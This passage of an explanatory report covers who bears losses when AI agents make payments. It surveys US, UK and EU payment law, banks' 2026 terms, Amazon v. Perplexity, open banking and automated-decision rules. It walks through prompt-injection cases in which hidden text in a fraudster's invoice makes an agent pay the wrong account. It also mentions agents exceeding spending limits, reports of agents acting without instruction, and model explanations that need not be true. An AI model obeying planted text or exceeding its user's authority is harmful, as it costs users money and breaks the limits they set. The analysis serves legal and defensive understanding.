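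Prompt injection is the hardest case. A user could argue that the fraudster who planted the hidden text really initiated the transfer and had no authority to do so. Another official comment partly supports this, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud. But the fraudster in this case never obtained the login or card. The hidden text caused the agent to send the money using access it already had, and a bank would say that the user had given it that access.

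The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, describes this uncertainty as a gap in the Act and warns that the general limit on consumers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved".

### Why a credit card is safer

Credit cards fall under a different federal law, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, however late the cardholder reports it. Its definition of unauthorised use is narrower than Regulation E's, because a payment counts as authorised if the person making it had apparent authority. A user who stores a card with an agent may well have given it that authority. The official comments on credit cards also contain the same rule about people who exceed their permission, so a credit card gives little extra protection against an agent that overspends.

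Credit card rules give much more protection against a fake shop. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, even if the payment was authorised, by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement. They can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. Regulation E has no similar right for debit cards, and a debit card user's money has already left the account.

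Card companies can also promise more than the law requires. Benton notes that networks such as Visa and Mastercard typically set a zero-liability rule for unauthorised debit card payments, with some exclusions. A bank that includes this promise in its account terms has to honour it. But the promise covers only unauthorised payments, so it doesn't settle whether customers are protected when an agent pays wrongly.

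American Express has gone further with Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which extends the company's safeguards to transactions that AI agents carry out, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. Such a promise can settle who pays without a court having to define "person", but only for the company's cardholders and on its conditions.

### The UK's two routes

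British customers can recover money from their bank in two ways. The first is for payments they never authorised. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 count a payment as authorised only when the customer has agreed to it, using the method arranged with the bank. Otherwise, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. It can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or login. The customer bears the full loss if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their security details. The gross negligence exception makes the British rule stricter on customers than the American one, since handing a password to an obscure agent might qualify.

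The second route is for people tricked by a fraudster into making a payment themselves. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must generally carry out its customer's clear instructions even if a fraudster has deceived the customer. Since October 2024, however, banks have had to reimburse most victims for transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and can deduct up to £100 from the refund. Customers can lose this protection if they are grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning from the bank. The rules protect consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a low turnover. They do not apply to card payments.

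A payment made by a deceived agent might not qualify under either route. In a hypothetical example from RUSI, a very small business's agent obeys hidden instructions in a fraudster's invoice. The bank can say that the owner consented in advance to routine payments below £1,000 and that the agent used the agreed login, which would rule out the first route. The second route requires a fraudster to manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer into transferring money, and the owner never saw the invoice.

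The owner can reasonably reply that the bank should not treat the agent as the owner's tool when deciding consent but as separate from the owner when deciding deception. If the agent is merely a tool, deceiving it should count as deceiving the owner. If it is separate enough that the owner was not deceived, it is harder to say that the owner consented to what it did. The bank could answer that people can consent to a whole class of payments in advance, but only a human can be deceived.

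English criminal law once had a similar problem, because courts doubted that anyone could deceive a machine. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false statement can count as fraud even if it is made to a device that responds without human intervention. The reimbursement rules could adopt similar wording. Until they do, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between banks and customers, or a court would have to decide whether a fraud on an agent is a fraud on its user.

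A British bank usually checks whether the name on a new payee's account matches the one the payer entered. If an agent receives a "no match" warning and continues, it is unclear whether the user counts as having ignored it, since only the agent read it.

### The EU's authentication rules

EU law has similar rules on unauthorised payments, but no general right to reimbursement for deceived payers. Under the second Payment Services Directive, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss from a lost or stolen card or login, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

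The Directive puts more weight on preventing such payments. It requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. The payer must pass two independent checks of different kinds, chosen from something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the resulting code must also be tied to the exact amount and payee, so that it stops working if either changes.

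These rules are designed for payments where somebody is there to pass the checks. An agent can store a password but cannot supply its user's fingerprint. Some payments are exempt, including online card payments up to €30, payments to payees the customer has put on a trusted list, and regular payments of the same amount to the same payee. A household agent could pay the rent every month without its user, but would normally need the user to approve a roofer's first invoice.

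If the bank does not require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. This gives banks a financial reason to require it. But authentication does little for a user who looks at the approval screen and confirms a payment to the wrong account, because the code is then valid for exactly that amount and account.

Some providers could operate under an existing licence for payment initiation services, which start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. If a payment made through such a service is unauthorised, the customer's bank must refund it first and can then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. The user would not have to work out which company made the mistake. But this covers only unauthorised payments, so if an agent paid wrongly while acting within a badly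 worded permission, the user would bear the loss.

The roofer's €1,200 is a different case because no fraud occurred. The agent copied an account number from a different job, and under EU law a bank that pays the account number it received has carried out the payment correctly. The bank has to make reasonable efforts to get the money back but does not have to refund it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer authorises a transfer in euros, so the bank should have warned that the roofer's name did not match the account. If the bank skipped the check, it would owe the user a refund. If the agent read the warning and paid anyway, the user would bear the loss unless the recipient returned the money or the agent's provider had to compensate the user.

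In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to reform these rules through a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply after formal adoption and a transition period. It would require a bank to refund a consumer deceived by a fraudster posing as that bank, if the consumer reports the fraud to the police. This requirement would not cover a false invoice from a roofer.

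Under another part of the deal, according to the Parliament's summary, a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes would count as unauthorised. A user could argue that hidden text in an invoice changed the payment by giving the agent a new account number, but the bank could reply that nobody changed the order after the agent sent it.

### Four payments under four sets of rules

The table shows who would probably bear most of the loss if nobody approved the individual payment. In the first case, a thief steals a login or card number that the user stored with the agent.

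| What happens | US bank account or debit card | US credit card | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen credentials | Bank, if the customer reports it in time | Card issuer | Bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent | Bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| The agent exceeds its spending limit | User, until they notify the bank | Probably the user | Probably the user | Probably the user |
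| Hidden text in an invoice redirects the payment | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled, because neither route clearly applies | Unsettled, with no second route |
| The agent pays a fake shop | User, unless the card network's dispute process helps | Card issuer, if the user disputes the charge | Unsettled for transfers; the card issuer for most credit card purchases over £100 | User, unless the card network's dispute process helps |

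In the second row, a limit that the bank itself enforced would stop the payment. This protection is stronger than any of the refund rules and does not depend on what counts as a person or as consent.

A user's approval changes some of these results, and the effect depends on the country. Suppose the user in the hacked-invoice example sees a plausible approval screen and confirms the payment. In the United States, this weakens their claim because the consumer has now initiated the transfer, and they could lose the whole sum. In the UK, it strengthens their claim because a fraudster has now deceived a human into paying, and the user could recover all but £100.

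Protection also depends on the kind of account. The very small business in RUSI's example could use either British route, but Regulation E would not protect a similar American business.

### What American banks changed in autumn 2026

Several large American banks acted before a court or regulator had decided who bears these losses. JPMorgan Chase changed the terms of its digital services on 27 October. Colliander reports that these terms prohibit third parties from logging in with a customer's details, and that a customer who lets in an outside AI system anyway accepts all risks and losses, even if the agent does something unintended. JPMorgan Chase's general website *Terms of use* also make customers responsible if an agent misinterprets their instructions or "exceeds the authority you gave it". Also on 27 October, Bank of America warned its customers not to share their login details with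 AI agents.

Citi followed in mid-November. Under its new terms, customers bear the loss even if an AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked, according to a TechCrunch report that Colliander cites. The terms do not apply to Citi's own agents. PNC changed its terms the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, attracted the most attention. In its notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank says that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you" and that customers have responsibilities for managing the tool's access. The agreement itself uses stronger wording, with a clause quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) that treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not promise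 to check whether an agent has permission or to monitor what it does.

A customer must also revoke the agent's permission in time, keep proof of this and show it to the bank on request. The customer remains responsible until the bank learns that the permission has been revoked. The trade newspaper American Banker, which first reported this condition, said Wells Fargo appeared to be the first bank to link a customer's liability to such proof. Wells Fargo's notice to customers does not mention the condition.

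The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers answer for people they let into an account, by treating everything a customer's representative did as authorised, including transactions "you did not want or intend". But a representative was a person whom the bank could identify. Wells Fargo gave customers tools to appoint some representatives and limit what they could do, and each of those representatives had their own username and password. An outside agent that logs in as the customer is not a person the bank can identify, has no login of its own and is not covered by these tools.

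### What the terms cannot do

Bank terms cannot override mandatory legal rights, and Colliander notes that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase both accept this in their agreements. Under Regulation E, a bank cannot use a contract to increase a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, and consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The effect of the new terms on consumers therefore depends on the kind of loss.

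Citi's terms change little for an agent that overspends, because the official comment probably already makes the user responsible. The terms look much weaker for a hacked AI tool. The customer gave access to the tool's provider, not to the hacker, who is a different person with no authority. A transfer by the hacker therefore fits the definition of an unauthorised transfer, and the bank could not use its terms to avoid the usual limits on the customer's liability. Citi might argue that the provider's access covers everything done through the tool, but this would stretch a rule about trusted people to cover strangers.

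The demand for proof is also open to challenge. Under Regulation E, a customer, or someone acting on their behalf, can notify the bank in person, by phone or in writing. The notice takes effect once the customer has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank. The rules do not require the customer to prove that they have also switched off the agent, so a bank that refused a refund without this proof could be adding a condition that the regulation does not allow.

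Business customers are in a weaker position because Regulation E does not protect them, so who bears the loss may depend much more on the contract. Faisal reports that Wells Fargo's new section also covers business banking.

Even consumers may wait a long time for a court ruling. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. But the May version of the Wells Fargo agreement required arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions. If those terms still apply, a customer who lost $700 would usually have to bring an individual claim before a private arbitrator, whose decision would not bind anyone else.

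Regulators could act sooner. In December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave AI agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

### The banks' reasons and the case against them

Wells Fargo told American Banker that customers can give and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank cannot always see when permission has ended. For example, a customer could disconnect an agent in the agent's own app on Monday and blame it for a payment made on Tuesday, and the bank would have no record of the disconnection.

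American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports on a panel whose members said that banks had built their defences for humans but now faced a threat from software with a customer's own credentials. According to the panel, banks did not know how to confirm that an agent was authorised to act. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that agents the banks had not vetted were already getting into customers' accounts. A bank did not choose such an agent, cannot test it and earns nothing from it. If it had to refund every mistake, customers who never use agents would help to pay for those who do.

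Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals rather than every click. This is an argument against making them bear the loss under a rule that treats each payment as the customer's own decision. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the compliance company Wolters Kluwer, asked in American Banker what happens if a customer does everything right and can prove they told the agent to stop, but it continues anyway. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the answer may depend on whether the customer also told the bank.

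Most users also cannot supervise an agent well enough to prevent losses. Participants in Anthropic's market experiment did not notice which of their agents had got them worse prices. A user may not learn of a payment until it appears on a statement. A bank can compare the payment with millions of others, delay it or ask about it, but it has less reason to do so if it bears none of the loss.

Banks may also have commercial motives for restricting agents. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks are locking out other companies' agents while building their own. Colliander notes that agents that move savings to the highest interest rate could make deposits more expensive for banks. The household agent, told to keep savings at the best available rate, would cost its user's bank money even if it never made a mistake. The security concerns may still be valid, but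 these motives are a reason to ask why a bank's own agent should come with better terms than a rival's.

A fairer rule would divide losses according to who could have prevented them. The user would be responsible for vague instructions, the bank for ignoring a warning or notice, and the provider for an agent that broke a clear limit. Payment law currently places most of the loss on either the bank or the customer instead, depending on whether the payment was authorised. It does not cover the agent's provider unless the provider holds a payment licence.

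### What a signed payment record proves

Many of these disputes are about evidence, because the bank can see that the login was valid but not what the user told the agent. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, with the support of more than 60 organisations, to supply the missing record. The protocol is a shared technical format that lets agents, shops and payment companies exchange signed documents called mandates.

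In its original form, the protocol has three of them:

1. An intent mandate records what the user wants when they will not be present for the purchase, such as "running shoes, size 42, under $120, before Friday".
2. A cart mandate records the exact goods, price and shop. If the user is present, they sign it before the agent pays.
3. A payment mandate tells the card network and bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

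The signatures are cryptographic. A secret key on the user's device produces a code from the text of the mandate, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code against the text. If someone changes the price from $120 to $210 after signing, the check fails.

A valid signature therefore proves that someone with access to the user's key signed this exact text, but not that the user read or understood it, that the agent interpreted it sensibly, or that the shop is honest. Similarly, under existing UK and EU law, a bank's record that someone used a card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

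Signed records would help most when an agent exceeds its spending limit. If the intent mandate has a maximum of €500 and the agent spends €700, the bank or shop can compare the two figures and reject the payment. If the payment goes through anyway, the user can show that it broke the limit and that the companies with the mandate could have known. Under Regulation E, however, the user might still be liable for an agent that exceeded its authority.

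The record is less useful against a fake shop. The fraudsters who copied the Russell & Bromley website could use their own key to sign a cart for loafers. The signature would be valid and the price within the limit, but the buyer would never receive the shoes. The network would also need to check who owns the key, as card networks do when they accept a new shop.

The record could even hurt the user in a prompt injection attack. Suppose a business owner signs a mandate to "pay suppliers' invoices under £1,000", and hidden text makes the agent pay £900 to a fraudster. The payment fits the words of the mandate, so the bank has signed evidence that the owner agreed to it. A mandate that named each supplier and its account number would have exposed the fraud, but the owner would have to update it whenever a supplier changed banks.

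Signed records could also solve Wells Fargo's difficulty with withdrawn permission. If an agent's app sent the bank a signed and dated notice whenever a user disconnected the agent, the bank would know at once and the customer would not have to prove that they had withdrawn permission. Regulation E already allows a third party to give notice on the customer's behalf, so banks and providers could do this without a change in the law if they agreed on how to send the notice.

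## May a bank or a shop refuse a customer's agent?

In the United States, a bank or shop can usually refuse a customer's agent even if the customer has authorized the agent to act. EU law gives customers a limited right to pay from their accounts through a licensed outside company. The conflict arises because the agent follows the customer's instructions but has to use the computers of a bank or shop that has not agreed to let it.

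### Two ways into an account

An agent can sign in with the customer's own username and password. It then has access to the same pages and can do almost anything the customer can, including adding payees or changing the postal address. The bank cannot restrict this login to reading balances, and the customer may have to change the password to shut the agent out.

The alternative is a separate connection between the bank and an outside company. The customer signs in on the bank's own page and chooses what to share, and the bank gives the company a token, a long code that gives access only to what the customer chose. The company never sees the password, and the bank can cancel the token without affecting the customer's own login. Banks already let budgeting apps such as Quicken read account data, and Muse gets its users' balances through Plaid.

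A bank can identify a company that connects with a token and limit what that company does, but one that logs in with the customer's password looks like an ordinary customer. One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorised one.

### What the banks decided in October 2026

On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would block outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. Within a week, Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab also said that outside agents could not move customers' money. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS, though that counts only the attempts Schwab recognised.

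JPMorgan told Hong that it supports "secure, customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers" (companies such as Plaid). Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi also allows read-only access through some of these providers. Bank of America describes its restriction as temporary. It wants to settle who is liable for payments an agent authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. At these banks, a household agent could notice that the savings earn too little interest, but the user would have to move them.

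Even so, unnamed sources told Mills that banks had found agents inside customers' accounts, usually with the customer's permission and login. They also said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

The evidence that agents act on their own is weak. Morgan Stanley, which has also begun blocking agents, told Mills it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The newsletter article *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) calls the most alarming claims unverified. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so they would struggle to show that an agent had acted alone.

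### Security or cheap deposits?

Banks have a strong security reason to refuse agents that log in with a customer's password. The agent's provider holds another copy of the password that a thief could steal, and if software routinely logs in as customers, a bank will find it harder to spot criminals' software doing the same. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note on a crime campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. Criminals were using those agents, so blocking customers' agents would not have stopped them, but the campaign helps to explain why banks want to know whose software they are dealing with.

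A bank has a weaker case for refusing a separate connection that allows payments within limits. Scalable Capital allows something similar for trades that its customers approve. A bank could use the same design for transfers to payees the customer has already approved.

Banks have a financial reason to delay accepting customers' agents. The chief economist at Apollo, an investment firm, warned in a report that AI assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%. At those rates, a customer with $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10.

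JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to Albu. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. That is a worst case, because customers need some of this money for bills and wages and many would never use an agent. But the loss could affect more than the banks' shareholders, because banks use cheap deposits to fund loans.

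The banks are also building rivals to the agents they block. JPMorgan is working on Smart Cash, a service that sweeps up idle cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. A customer who can automate savings only with the bank's own tool may never see a better rate elsewhere. Even so, Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise such software and who is liable for its mistakes.

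A bank concerned only about security would offer outside agents a safer way to make payments once it had built one, whereas a bank protecting its deposits would limit those agents to read-only access for as long as it could.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Shops have similar conflicts with agents, and one such conflict led to the leading American court ruling. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue.

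According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), when a user asks Perplexity's Comet assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant send a line of text identifying itself, which would have let Amazon block it.

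Amazon objected that Perplexity did not disclose when its assistant was shopping and sent sensitive data to Perplexity's own servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Perplexity argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to keep showing ads to shoppers.

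An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can shut out another company even if users have willingly given that company their passwords. Judge Maxine Chesney applied this approach to an AI agent on 9 March 2026, when she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had done so before. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found Comet lacked Amazon's authorisation, whatever permission the user had given. The Ninth Circuit suspended the ban during Perplexity's appeal.

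On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban altogether. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user's browser had done all the communicating with Amazon, so they concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. They also feared that Amazon's interpretation could make it a crime to use an AI browser.

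Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's assistant can therefore keep shopping on Amazon without breaching a court order. The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon could still win, because the rulings so far concern only the temporary ban.

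### Whose permission counts?

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the user's permission was enough, because it found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers. ZwillGen, a law firm, adds that the court did not rule out that a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains access. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, argues that users operate the tool. Users choose the goal, but Perplexity's servers determine the steps to reach it, so who operates the tool is less clear than with an ordinary browser.

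The ruling may not protect the newest agents. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer, so a shop may receive requests directly from a machine that OpenAI runs rather than through a browser on the user's computer. Ropes & Gray warns that a court could treat this design differently. If so, a Dot and a Comet assistant could buy the same kettle on the same user's instructions, and only OpenAI might face a CFAA claim.

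Users also take on some risk when the law treats them as the ones accessing the site. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's warning that its holding covers only "access" under the CFAA. In a comment on that post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. A bank could also cite the ruling in a refund dispute to argue that an agent is merely its customer's tool.

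Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, as the court noted in a footnote. LinkedIn enforced its own terms against the data company hiQ. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn did not count as unauthorised access under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban.

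The ruling also doesn't oblige a shop to let agents in. American businesses can generally choose whom they deal with, within the limits of competition and discrimination law, and can use software to keep others out. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon.com from it entirely (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

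### What open banking gives customers

Bank customers have a stronger claim than shoppers to use an agent because open-banking rules require banks to share account data with other companies at the customer's request. In Europe the rules also cover some payments.

| What the agent wants to do | United States (2024 rule, under reconsideration) | EU (second Payment Services Directive) |
|---|---|---|
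| Read balances and transactions | Yes, once the rule applies | Yes, for payment accounts, through a licensed company |
| Tell the bank to make a payment | No | Yes, from payment accounts, through a licensed company |
| Open a savings account or change an address | No | No |

The American rule implements section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains that the rule requires banks with at least $850 million in assets to share account terms, personal account information and 24 months of transactions with consumers and the third parties they authorise. These banks must also share account details that another company could use to collect a payment, but the rule doesn't require them to carry out an agent's instructions. JPMorgan's policy of sharing data while blocking actions therefore fits the rule.

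Even the right to data is uncertain. The largest banks were due to comply with the CFPB's rule in April 2026, but in October 2025 a federal court barred the agency from enforcing it while the agency reconsiders it. In its 2025 notice *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, the CFPB asked who can act as a consumer's "representative". Limiting the term to people with a legal duty of loyalty to the consumer could exclude most companies that offer agents.

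The CFPB sent a new proposal for White House review in August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The CFPB had not released the text when PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* appeared. One option was to let banks charge for data after a set number of free requests, which could be expensive for an agent that checks balances every hour.

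In the EU, a bank must let a licensed company start payments from a customer's online payment account, and cannot require a contract first. It can refuse access only for objective, documented reasons linked to fraud or unauthorised access, and must report the refusal to its regulator. A bank would therefore find it hard to defend a blanket ban on outside agents moving money if the agent's provider had the right licence. The customer would still have to authenticate most payments.

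The EU right would cover only part of what an agent must do to keep a household's savings at the best rate. An agent with a licensed provider could start a transfer out of the current account, but it would have no right to open the new savings account. Many savings accounts also fall outside the rules because customers cannot use them to pay other people.

### Agents that say who they are

Banks and shops could distinguish more finely between agents if agents identified themselves. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, for this purpose. It covers how an agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and works with a company on tasks "from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage", according to Sierra's description, quoted by Hong. Beliūnas reports that some of the banks that block agents are helping to design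 Meta's official method for agents to gain access.

Other schemes put a cryptographic signature on each request an agent sends. The documentation for MPP, a protocol for payments by software, describes two. Web Bot Auth lets a website check the signature against a trusted online directory. Visa's version also shows the shop whether the agent is there to browse or to pay. In MPP, each signature includes the time and a number used only once, so nobody can copy an old request and send it again.

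A valid signature can show which provider an agent comes from, but not what its user has allowed it to do. A draft on agent security published through the IETF, the internet standards body, makes the same distinction, though it is an individual proposal and not a standard. A bank would therefore also need a record of the user's permission, such as the signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol.

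An agent that identifies itself honestly can also end up worse off. If Perplexity had agreed to label its assistant, Amazon could have blocked it. EU payment law deals with this by requiring banks to give access to licensed companies, which must identify themselves with a digital certificate. American agents have no such right of access, so a provider that adopts Poppy depends on each bank and shop to accept its agent.

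Someone also has to decide which agents belong in a trusted directory. Meta is helping to write the protocol while competing with other providers, and large banks may prefer to deal with a few big companies. A customer who runs an open-source agent on a home computer may have no company to vouch for it, even if the agent has never made a wrong payment.

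## What protects people when an agent decides about work, credit, housing or care?

Laws in the EU and parts of the United States give people some protection when an employer, lender or landlord uses software to turn them down, and most of that protection also applies when the software is an agent. People have much less protection when their own agent declines an interview or gives up a medical appointment, because the rules are written for institutions making decisions about other people.

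### Article 22 and the credit score

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

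The exceptions allow an institution to automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Decisions based on health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent to the use of that data.

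In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly, holding that a credit agency makes one when it calculates a score that lenders rely on heavily. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighed the factors behind it, and argued that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

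In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit agency's automated check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know how the agency had used their data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome might be. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

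The SCHUFA ruling makes it hard for an employer to argue that its agent only advises. If managers nearly always interview the people at the top of the agent's ranking, the ranking probably counts as a decision. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 and the AI Act's high-risk rules among the rules that apply to a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejections.

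The duty to explain may be harder to meet. A language model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning on request, but Reed and colleagues warn that the account need not be true. An employer that passes it on to a rejected applicant may unknowingly give a false explanation.

Article 22 may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The UK has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions if the institution provides safeguards.

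### Reasons for refusal and Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but several older laws apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific main reasons or how to get them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders, employers and landlords to notify anyone they turn down because of a report from a credit or background-check agency. Neither law has an exception for software that is too complex to explain.

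Discrimination law covers deliberate bias. It also covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification, which American lawyers call disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, the software supplier, rather than the employers.

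In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed most of the case to continue. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' legal agent if they had given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies, but they make it harder for a company that sells a hiring agent to argue that only its customers can discriminate.

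Private lawsuits like this one matter more since April 2025, when an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

### California and Colorado

Two states have gone further, and companies must comply with both states' rules from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's privacy rules cover technology that fully or substantially replaces human decisions in areas such as jobs, credit, housing and healthcare. Businesses must tell people before using it, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. The rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which leaves out many small firms. Separate civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that California's employment discrimination law covers automated systems.

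Colorado's threshold is lower. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software whose output "materially influences" a decision about education, work, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential public services, even if a person makes the final choice. The institution must tell people that it uses such software. If the outcome is bad for them, the institution has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

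This law replaced a stricter one from 2024 that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists what the legislature dropped, including a duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. President Trump attacked the old law in a December 2025 executive order, and the Justice Department supported an AI developer's lawsuit against it, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) identified the developer as xAI and warned in May that the case could delay the new law too. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

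Enforcement may be light at first. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber wanted a binding delay of at least a year, while the privacy group EPIC and other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

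Colorado mostly exempts healthcare. Hospitals, clinics and health insurers only have to give patients a general notice that they use such technology, with more detail if they use it to help decide who gets financial assistance. A Denver clinic could therefore use an agent to rank appointment requests without having to explain the ranking to any patient.

### Applications that nobody rejects

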